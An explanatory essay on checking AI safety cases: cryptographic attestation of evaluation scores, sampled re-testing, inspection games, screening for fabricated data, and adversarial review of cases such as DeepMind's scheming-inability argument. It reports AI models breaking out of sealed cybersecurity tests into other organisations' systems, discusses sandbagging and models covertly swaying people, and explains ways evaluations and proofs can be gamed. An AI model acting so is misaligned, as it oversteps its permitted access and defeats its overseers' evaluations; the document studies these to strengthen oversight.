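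*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's version of this technology. The developer sends in an encrypted model and the auditor an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can check this record. If the company also serves the model from an enclave, customers can confirm that they are using the model that was tested.

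The prototype, which ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small Llama model, was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of ordinary use on a graphics chip (GPU), but their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The lower figure fits the price of running the model on an ordinary processor with no enclave. The team expected a GPU version to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on an Nvidia H100, a GPU that supports enclaves, showing a slowdown of only 3 to 15 percent, so cost is probably no longer the main objection.

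Readers must still trust the chip's maker, including its secret keys and internal software, and the chip's resistance to attackers who try to infer or disturb its work from outside. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips and letting readers decide which to trust, but a flaw in any one chip could then leak the model or the questions.

Memory limits also forced the prototype to test a compressed model, which answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the fuller version on the GPU. This error is dangerous in an inability case because it makes the model look less capable than it is. A proportional drop would turn a failing score of 32.5 percent on the puzzles into a passing score of about 28 percent, and the developer would have a genuine attestation of that pass.

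A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. The developer runs the computation and produces a proof, a file that anyone can use to verify the result without seeing the weights. Forging one would require breaking well-studied cryptography. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues produced early proofs that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score on a public set of questions. Anyone could check such a proof, but would still have to trust the software that translated the model into a form suitable for proving. The method was practical only for small models, and Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave.

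Such proofs have since come to need much less computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that particular weights produced a particular reply. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and attaches a proof to the reply. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor, without access to the model.

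Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 handled about 110 tokens a second, at roughly 72 times the normal GPU cost and 94 times under the heaviest load. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

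By default, each proof covers only the model's most likely next token. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter. For a test of 1,000 questions at 1,024 tokens each, these figures imply under three hours of proving on one GPU, 19 gigabytes of proofs and about five hours of checking, which an AI company could easily manage.

It suits the hacking puzzles much less well, because the model may take a very long series of steps that each depend on the earlier ones, and Anthropic's measurements used windows of only 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers every token in a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg, who has a competing system, also points out that FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes among likely tokens, and that a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one. A dishonest tester could therefore cut off an attempt just before the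 model reached the solution and still produce a valid proof.

FlashProve also bases its proof on a stand-in for the original model, a version that calculates only with whole numbers to avoid the rounding problem. Solberg reports that this version's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. Song considers it the basic flaw in such systems that the company isn't serving the model the proof describes. In an inability case, the developer would need to show that the stand-in is no weaker than the original at the dangerous task.

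Other designs have different drawbacks. Solberg's Sable proves that whole replies were computed correctly, including the random choices, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens, but this takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as producing the replies. About 20,000 proofs also leak enough information to reveal secret weights, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Song's design leaves the company's normal system unchanged and checks a random sample of the computation. With the default settings, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass.

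Song also had to guard against the trick from the start of this section. If half of the computation is bad, ten random checks will all miss it about once in 1,024 tries, so a cheater could prepare a few thousand versions in private and submit one that passes. Song's main setting uses 105 checks in each of three categories, which leaves almost no chance of success even after 2⁶⁴ tries.

Anyone relying on FlashProve must still trust its cryptography and the program that checks the proofs. Claude helped build the system, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Mistakes in the program that generates the proofs might expose the weights, though they are less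 of a threat to honesty, because a sound checker rejects a false proof whoever produced it.

A proof also does not establish that the company committed to the right weights. The company could weaken a copy of the model, commit to that copy and truthfully prove that every answer came from it. Evaluators could rule this out for a public model if the replies sent to customers came with proofs for the same commitment. That would not help with a model the company uses only internally.

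### What a computer-checked proof has that a safety case lacks

In mathematics, people can now accept a result without trusting its author. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, which did not depend on Alpöge or Claude being honest.

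They still had to trust the checking program, which is a good reason to use more than one. They also had to check that the final theorem really was the Riemann hypothesis. A dishonest author could define a term in an unusual way, add a convenient assumption, or leave a step blank using the placeholder Lean provides for unfinished work. But Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the statement itself is short enough for an expert to read. For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and contained no placeholders.

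Nobody can write "the model cannot break into the control network of a water company" in Lean, because whether it is true depends on real networks and attackers. Cryptography can establish that the model failed 27 of the forty puzzles, but not how well those puzzles represent real networks and attackers.

If the designer replaces three solvable puzzles before the developer commits to the plan, and the tester writes "one attempt, no browser" into it, the score will be too low. The hash will still match, the log will be complete, and the enclave's attestation will correctly show that the right model took the planned test. Somebody who knows how real attackers work has to read the plan to notice the problem and object.

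## Repeating a sample of the tests and screening the numbers

Where cryptographic proof is impractical, an outsider can confirm a reported score by running the test again. Repeating every test would take about as much work as the original testing, so an auditor might repeat a random sample instead.

### How many results to repeat

Suppose a large safety case contains 200 test results, each of them a score on a different set of tasks, and 10 are false. An auditor picks 20 at random and re-runs them. The chance of picking only honest results is the number of ways to choose 20 from the 190 honest ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 20 from all 200:

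C(190, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.34

The auditor therefore finds at least one false result about 66 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would have to re-run 51 tests.

| Results re-run, out of 200 | Chance of finding at least one if 10 are false | Chance of finding it if only 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 51 | 95% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 190 | 100% | 95% |

The number of tests to repeat hardly depends on the size of the case if the share of false results stays the same. If 100 of 2,000 results are false, a random sample of about 58 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But sampling is a poor way to find a single false result, and sometimes one is enough to mislead.

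The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons, sensibly bases its sample size on the smallest diversion that would matter. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency considers the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defective items to supply a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material for a bomb.

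An auditor of a safety case can likewise ask how many false results it would take to change the conclusion. In the puzzle test, the model fails the developer's limit if it solves 12 of the 40. Suppose the developer reports that it solved 4. At least eight of the 36 reported failures would have to be false for the true score to reach 12, and an auditor who regrades 11 of those failures at random has about a 96 percent chance of catching one. If the developer reports 11 solved, one false failure is enough, so the auditor has to regrade all 29. (There is no need to sample the successes, since nobody trying to show that a model is incapable would invent one.)

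By the same reasoning, the auditor should repeat the test behind every one of the 200 results that could change the conclusion by itself, and sample only the rest.

These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false result. If it does so only 80 percent of the time, the auditor's chance of catching at least one of 10 false results with 20 re-runs drops from 66 to 57 percent. Re-runs of AI tests are likely to miss some false results, because a tester who lowered each score by a few points could attribute the difference to normal variation between runs.

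Looking at all the differences together helps with this. The IAEA compares each item's declared value with its own measurement and investigates if the gap exceeds a threshold. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* analyses the effect of adding a second test that uses the combined difference across a group of items. Suppose honest scores vary by about 5 percentage points from run to run, and the auditor's 20 re-runs average 4 points higher than the developer's. A gap of that size on one test could easily be luck, but an average gap of that size over 20 tests would arise by luck less than one time in a hundred.

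### Drawing the sample

A tester who knows which results the auditor will repeat can report those honestly and falsify others. The developer should therefore commit to all the results, for example by publishing their hashes, before anyone draws the sample. If the draw comes first, or the results can still change afterwards, the developer can correct the sampled results before the auditor checks them.

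Somebody other than the developer must also draw the sample. In the example above, 34 percent of random samples of 20 contain no false result. A dishonest team drawing its own sample could keep drawing random samples until it got one of these, which would take about three attempts on average.

The auditor might also be dishonest, or might have habits that the testers learn. One solution is for both sides to agree on a formula that turns public lottery numbers into a list of results to check, then apply it to the first draw after the developer commits to its results. Neither side can then influence which results are chosen, and anyone can verify the choice later.

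Predictable checks can fail in practice. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) reports that in 1997 Munich's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers often recognised them before they could check any tickets.

### When cheating stops paying

Random re-testing can also discourage falsification, even of results that the auditor never gets to. An inspection game is a mathematical model of someone who might break a rule and an inspector who can't check everything. Let G be what a contributor gains from a falsification that goes undetected, and L what they lose if caught. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating brings them on average

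(1 − p) × G − p × L

The expected gain from cheating is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for a country deciding whether to break an arms control treaty.

An audit may miss the falsification, and the general version of the game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes this possibility. The chance of being caught is then the probability of an audit multiplied by the probability that the audit detects the falsification. With invented values of 10 for G and 40 for L, the chance of being caught must exceed 10/50, or 20 percent. If audits detect 80 percent of falsifications, the probability of an audit must exceed 25 percent.

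By this standard, re-running 20 of 200 results is too little to deter someone who needs to falsify only one. Their chance of being caught is 10 percent times 80 percent, or 8 percent, so the penalty would have to be more than 115 to deter them. Someone who has to falsify ten results for the same gain faces the 57 percent chance of being caught worked out above, and is better off being honest.

False alarms weaken the deterrent because honest people can be punished too. Suppose 30 percent of honest results fail to match when the auditor repeats them, and the company punishes every mismatch as fraud. The audit probability then has to exceed about 36 percent, instead of 25, to deter fraud. It's better to investigate mismatches and punish only confirmed fraud.

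The auditor has incentives too. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that in the standard solution to the simplest inspection game, where the two sides choose at the same time, how often each side cheats or audits depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. If an audit costs 1 and catching a cheat is worth 20 to the auditor, contributors cheat 5 percent of the time whatever the penalty. If they cheated less, audits would no longer be worth their cost and the auditor would stop doing them. A harsher penalty therefore leads to fewer audits and leaves the rate of cheating unchanged.

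The solution assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise, which the paper describes as a limitation. Real auditors are less calculating, but a company might well cut its audit budget after two years of audits that found nothing. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can do better by announcing a strategy in advance, provided the other side believes it. A company could make its announcement believable by writing the audit rate into a contract that it can't easily cancel.

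Deterrence fails altogether for some people. If L is less than a quarter of G in the example, even auditing everything is not enough, because the chance of being caught can't exceed 80 percent. L could easily be that low where false scores are usually just corrected quietly. It could also be that low for an employee who expects to lose their job if the model fails the test, since being caught would leave them little worse off than telling the truth. And someone who believes that the release will save lives, or that a rival's model would be far worse, may not care about the penalty at all.

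The deterrence formula also assumes that the same person gets the gain and the penalty. If a manager receives the bonus while a junior tester takes the blame, a high audit rate does little to deter the manager. Re-testing then helps only by finding the false result, so an auditor who suspects that managers are pressuring testers should use the detection table instead.

Some evidence supports much lower audit rates, but it comes from a simulation. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) modelled 100 laboratories competing to publish. Careless laboratories published more, and new laboratories copied the most productive ones. Without audits, standards collapsed in nearly every run. Auditing about 2 percent of papers prevented the collapse in 95 percent of runs.

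So few audits were enough for two reasons. Each audit covered a laboratory's whole record and closed the laboratory if its error rate was among the worst third, a far heavier penalty than losing one paper. The model also assumed that audited laboratories and their close associates would become more careful afterwards. Barnett and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the associates' greater care, and they call for a real trial. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that included random re-checks, pollution auditors reported more truthfully, but the experiment also changed several other things at once.

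### Numbers that cannot be right

Screening the reported numbers takes much less work than re-running tests. If a developer reports that a model solved 43.7 percent of 40 puzzles, something is wrong, because solving 17 gives 42.5 percent, solving 18 gives 45 percent, and no score between those is possible.

Brown and Heathers turned this observation into a method in *The GRIM Test* (2017). The test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible given how many numbers were averaged. They looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible average, and 16 had several.

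Most of these were probably mistakes. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine sets. All nine confirmed at least one error, but only three articles needed extensive corrections. The 43.7 percent could also have an innocent explanation. If the team dropped eight faulty puzzles and the model solved 14 of the remaining 32, the true figure is 43.75 percent, and software that cuts off digits instead of rounding would print 43.7. The reviewer would still want to know why the team reported 40 puzzles.

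The test has little power when there are many items or few decimal places. With 40 puzzles and one decimal place, only 41 of the 1,001 figures from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so a made-up percentage would pass about 4 percent of the time. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, it would pass about 41 percent of the time. With a thousand puzzles or more, every figure to one decimal place is possible. Someone who makes up a count, such as 11 out of 40, and calculates the percentage from it will always pass.

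GRIM covers only averages, but within months Jordan Anaya had extended the idea to standard deviations, as Allard mentions in a post about GRIM. There is also a version for AI classifiers, which sort things into two groups. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 100 dangerous messages and 900 harmless ones. The developer reports that the filter caught 90 percent of the dangerous messages, judged 97 percent of all messages correctly, and was right about 85 percent of the messages it flagged. The first two figures mean that the filter judged 970 messages correctly, 90 of them dangerous and 880 harmless. It must therefore have wrongly flagged 20 harmless messages, so it was right about 90 of the 110 messages it flagged, which is 82 percent rather than the reported 85.

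*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) gives a general procedure that tries every possible number of correct answers in one group and looks for a number in the other group that would fit all the reported scores. If no pair fits, the scores can't have come from the experiment described. A free program, *mlscorecheck* (2023), applies such checks to 20 common measures and allows for rounding. Running it on a safety case would take a few minutes and is worth doing, but a fabricator who knows about the program can use it first to make sure that invented scores pass.

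### What raw data revealed in medical trials

Raw data are much harder to fake than a few averages, because the faker has to get many more patterns right. The best figures on this come from Carlisle (2020), *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, which analysed 526 trials submitted to the medical journal over about three years. Carlisle, one of the journal's editors, had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient for 153 of the trials, and he found false data in 67 of those trials (44 percent). He found false data in 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2 percent).

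"False" here includes honest mistakes such as wrong calculations. Carlisle separately counted what he called zombies, trials so badly flawed that he thought a journal would have to retract them. They made up 26 percent of the trials with spreadsheets and 1 percent of those without.

He found most of the problems by sorting and colouring the columns. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, he found copied blocks of patients by sorting on age, height and weight. In another, a run of numbers repeated down a column, and the authors explained that a medical student had made the data up. Three trials from the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed. Summary figures occasionally revealed a problem too. One trial reported 32 rates whose numerators were all even. If odd and even were equally likely, that would happen by chance about once in four billion.

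Comparing 44 with 2 percent is not fair, because the trials with spreadsheets were not chosen at random. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for data only when something looked suspicious, such as an author's history or an implausible result. The journal then began routinely asking for data from the seven countries that sent it the most manuscripts, including China, India and Egypt. Rates differed a lot between countries, and Carlisle wonders whether he looked harder at submissions from some of them.

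But suspicion explains less of the gap than one might expect. Only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets date from the earlier period, and eight of those contained false data. Of the 137 later ones, 59 (43 percent) contained false data. Comparing all trials, with or without spreadsheets, avoids the problem. Carlisle found false data in 4 percent of them before the change of policy and 29 percent after it. Dishonesty is unlikely to have increased sevenfold in the spring of 2019, so most of the false data had presumably been there all along.

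The 44 percent is still one editor's judgment and doesn't give the rate for medical trials in general. It may be too low for the trials he saw, since he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that for nine months from June 2023 the journal asked for patient data and computer code for every trial it sent to reviewers, which is a better way to choose trials to check.

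Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later submissions and found very little else that could have identified the worst ones. All 35 of the worst trials had patient data available. They tended to have fewer authors and each took place at a single centre, but the same was true of many sound trials. Researchers had registered 33 of the 35 in advance, so registration is not evidence that the data are real. On a standard checklist for bias, 34 percent of the worst trials were high risk, compared with 44 percent of trials with less serious problems.

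A reviewer of a safety case should therefore routinely ask for the raw material, including every transcript with its time, length and settings, even when nothing looks odd. In 84 percent of the trials Carlisle identified as false, the kind of averages that papers publish for patients at the start of a trial would not have triggered an investigation under the statistical threshold he describes.

Asking for raw data can have an effect before anyone reads the data. *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) describes what happened when Miyakawa, as editor of the journal *Molecular Brain*, requested raw data for 41 manuscripts whose results he thought too beautiful to be true. Researchers withdrew 21 of them, and he rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were incomplete or did not match the results. He had picked the 41 on suspicion, so these figures don't measure how common fabrication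 is, and some researchers may have had innocent reasons to withdraw. Fourteen of the 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts later appeared in other journals. A developer that can choose its reviewer could likewise withdraw its safety case, or have it rejected, and then take it to another reviewer.

Screening AI transcripts may be harder than screening spreadsheets. Carlisle caught people who found it tedious to invent thousands of numbers by hand and copied and pasted instead. A language model can now write thousands of varied, plausible transcripts of a model failing at puzzles. Repeating a clinical trial is expensive, but an auditor with access to the model can re-run a puzzle in hours. Transcripts are probably most useful for choosing what to re-run and for showing how hard the testers tried.

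### Records missing from the list

All these checks start from the records the auditor receives. If a run is missing from those records, a sample of any size will miss it too.

A recent case shows how this can happen without any dishonesty. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for occasions when a model had reached the real internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which this could have happened and found three break-ins to other organisations' systems. But the company had wanted to publish quickly and had relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, while assembling files for METR to examine, staff found the set, which contained a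 fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic disclosed this itself in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

METR could have re-read all 141,006 transcripts without finding the fourth incident. Nobody has alleged bad faith, but someone who wanted to hide a run could get the same result by leaving it in a folder the search didn't cover.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring, because a scan that caught only half of such incidents would find all four known ones one time in 16. However, its designers knew what those four looked like, so the scan may be worse at finding other kinds.

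Nuclear inspectors treat checking for omissions as a separate job. The IAEA has to verify both the correctness and the completeness of what countries declare, according to NEI Magazine. It learned the difference in Iraq, where inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War that had run alongside the declared material they had been checking.

To check that the list is complete, an auditor has to start from some other record. Financial auditors do this when they pick delivery notes from the warehouse and look for each one in the accounts. An AI auditor could pick random hours from the computing provider's bills and ask which listed run was using the machines. If unlisted runs took up 5 percent of the hours, a random sample of 59 hours would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The bills have to come directly from the provider. If the company owns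 its data centres, the auditor would need some other outside record, such as a test supplier's logs.

Two independent searches can also give an estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 runs with internet access and another finds 50, and 32 runs are on both lists. The second team found 32 of the first team's 40, or 80 percent. If it found the same share of all such runs, its 50 are 80 percent of a total of about 62. The two teams together have found 58, so both have missed about four. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same runs, as they would if someone had moved those runs where neither team was likely to look.

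## Attacking the argument: adversarial review and red teams

A case can pass every check described so far and still be slanted by what its authors chose to test and which doubts they mentioned. To find that slant, a reviewer has to try to show that the conclusion is wrong.

### Five steps for challenging a case

The reviewer begins by restating the claim to specify which version of the model it covers, which tools the model will have, who will use it and for how long, and what decision depends on the claim. In the puzzle example, the top claim is that the model cannot break into a water company's control network, but the developer tested the model working alone. If customers will work alongside it, the evidence doesn't match the claim.

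Next, the reviewer lists ways harm could occur, before looking at the developer's own list. The model could write an email that persuades an engineer at the water company to give away a password, so an attacker might not need a software flaw. The developer assumed that every break-in requires finding a flaw, so the argument fails even if the team measured the score honestly.

The reviewer then searches every claim, piece of evidence and argument step for defeaters. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a counter-example to a claim, like the stolen password. An undermining defeater is a reason to think the evidence is invalid. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is valid. For slanted evidence, the reviewer mostly needs undercutting defeaters, since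 the evidence is genuine.

The fourth step is to write the strongest counter-case, an argument with its own claims and evidence that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to prove that the system will cause harm. Authors can easily answer twenty separate doubts one at a time, but to answer a counter-case they have to deal with how the doubts combine.

Clymer and colleagues similarly suggested that reviewers should consider a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history counts against making developers argue only about risk, but it counts less against having somebody else attack the developer's argument.

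Finally, someone records how each doubt was resolved. For the puzzle example, part of the record might look like this.

| Doubt | Kind | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could trick an employee into giving away a password | Rebutting | Nobody had tested this | Open, so the developer must narrow the claim or run a new test |
| The logs may come from a weaker version of the model | Undermining | The fingerprint of the weights matched the release version | Closed by the reviewer who raised it |
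| The model might solve more puzzles with ten attempts at each | Undercutting | The tester tried this and the score rose above 30 percent | Confirmed, so the case fails |
| Real networks may be easier to attack than the puzzles | Undercutting | The developer argued that the difference is small | Still disputed, so the approver must decide |

A safety case's author should not be able to close a doubt alone, because a dishonest author could write "resolved" beside the most damaging entry.

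### Eliminating doubts

This way of reasoning goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues applied it to safety cases, and engineers now call the method eliminative argumentation. On this view, a successful test adds confidence only when somebody can name the doubt it removes.

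Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review had found no ambiguities, and the logs showed no user errors. They listed six doubts about this evidence, for example that the experts had reviewed an old design, and treated four as eliminated. The other two remained because nobody had yet shown that the test users and the conditions of use were typical. They write the result as "4 out of 6", but they care mostly about those two doubts.

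Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, warned against doing arithmetic with such counts. L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who formalised them, meant them only as rankings, partly because one doubt can matter much more than another. The counts are also easy to inflate. An author can think up twenty trivial doubts about the keypad, answer them all, and report "24 out of 26" with the same two problems unsolved.

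Graydon also describes three reasons that David Schum, a scholar of evidence, gave for doubting a witness's statement. The witness may not believe it, may believe it despite what they saw or heard, or may have seen or heard wrongly. If a tester writes that further effort brought no improvement, the tester could be lying, have ignored signs of improvement because a low score was welcome, or have lacked the skill to notice them. A reviewer who asks only whether the tester is honest will miss the last two possibilities.

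Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, starts instead from a positive argument that the system is safe and attaches doubts to it. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the judgement. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out rules that let a reviewer attach a doubt to any part of the case, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". The affected claim and everything that depends on it, up to the top claim, then count as unsupported. If the doubt proves right, the authors must change the case and perhaps the system. If they refute it, they can keep the refutation on file for later readers with the same worry.

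A dishonest author could exploit these rules in two ways. Under the method, a step counts as sound until somebody attaches a doubt, so a step nobody has read looks the same as one that has passed a hard review. And if the authors label a doubt as a "residual risk" and justify accepting it, the doubt no longer stops the case from passing. The case should therefore record who examined each step, and only the approver should be able to accept a residual risk.

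Assurance 2.0 also judges evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This is a good way to judge slanted evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a harmless model would get a low score on the puzzles 95 percent of the time. In a thorough test, a dangerous model would get one only 10 percent of the time, so a low score would raise a reviewer's confidence that the model was harmless from 50 percent to about 90 percent. If the tester allows one attempt and no browser, the logs would still be accurate, but a dangerous model might score low 60 percent of the time, and the same result would raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 61 percent.

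By default, the method adds doubts together. If a reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the score is wrong, a 5 percent chance that the threshold is wrong and a 10 percent chance that the puzzles are a poor stand-in, the doubt about the sub-claim is 20 percent. This is cautious, and it suits cases where people may be under the same pressure, because the chance that at least one of the three is wrong cannot exceed the sum, even if one manager slanted them all.

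### Six outsiders review Google DeepMind's case

The fullest public example of such a review is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. In 2025 DeepMind's researchers had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. They reasoned that a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that the model's test results showed it did not have both.

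Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

The reviewers had trouble with the claim itself. The claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers much more than scheming, while the wording in the paper's abstract was "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide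 on a release.

The case also lacked a description of the system. DeepMind had mostly tested the model alone, but employees would use it with tools, stored memory, access permissions and monitoring software. The reviewers drew up their own description with eleven components, of which DeepMind's tests covered one. The missing components matter to the argument because a model with little awareness of its situation could learn about it from its instructions or from notes saved in earlier sessions, and one with little stealth could still avoid notice by combining many small actions that each look harmless.

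The reviewers then looked for counter-examples to the central premise of DeepMind's argument, which was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Two faulty software releases had caused heavy losses without any stealth. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million.

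Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike fully counts. DeepMind might reply that both were accidents and that a company watching for sabotage would be more careful, but a saboteur could make a harmful change look careless. A third case, which the reviewers mention only in passing, may be the most relevant. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on bets that a fairly junior trader had hidden. This suggests that causing such a loss takes some stealth, but less than DeepMind assumed.

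The reviewers also read the sources DeepMind had cited, and found signs of slant. DeepMind had cited one paper for the view that situational awareness matters for deception, but hadn't mentioned that the paper also describes failures that don't require situational awareness. According to the diagram of the argument, the text would provide "threat modelling and examples" for the premise about human oversight, but it had only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. All of this could happen without bad faith, and checking numbers would not have caught it.

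The tests also provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on the model realizing that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two meaningfully supported the claim and two were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter, models had swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being detected. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini was poor at these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

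Two reviewers each searched one branch of the argument for defeaters, then criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already named. DeepMind deserves credit for that, but it had still expected the case to hold for the near future without saying how large the remaining risks were or why they were acceptable. A dishonest developer would have kept those 10 to itself, and the reviewers would have had to find all 20 themselves.

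The team ended with three counter-cases. The first was that the tests could not establish inability, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. The second was that DeepMind had assumed effective human oversight without describing it. The third was that other safety-critical industries never treat product testing as enough and also require evidence about how the company works. For example, a test result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next unless the company controls changes carefully.

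The reviewers' account of which methods helped is probably the most useful part for anyone planning a review. They recommend using counter-cases, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and having people form their own views before hearing anyone else's. Independent first readings turned up many of the doubts that the team later developed, and the more experienced members found the most. At the end, the team went back to those first notes and found several important points that nobody had followed up, including that a model needs no stealth where nobody is watching. Formally weighing the evidence helped less. The two people who did it looked at the evidence from new angles, but the results were not directly useful, and the team suggests it only if time permits.

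Bloomfield was one of the authors, so this was not a neutral trial of Assurance 2.0. No second team worked without the method, and the success of the first readings suggests that experienced people might have found much of this anyway. Some of the complaints were only that DeepMind had departed from a notation, but the objections about scope, oversight and the missing system description don't depend on notation and seem right.

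### When the conclusion is right but the case is weak

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR published its review of the matching part of Anthropic's August report about six months later.

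Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

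Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic had told METR about the missing answer in correspondence, which suggests carelessness rather than concealment, but a reader of the public report could not have found the mistake.

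METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only those five was itself a problem, because some of the other 11 may also have misread the question in the direction that suited the company, and nobody asked them to reconsider. The survey's wording also favored the answer that suited the company. Anthropic told respondents that it would use their answers to help rule a higher danger level in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

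Sixteen people is also a small sample. If 17 percent of the company's researchers had believed that the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 5 percent of the time.

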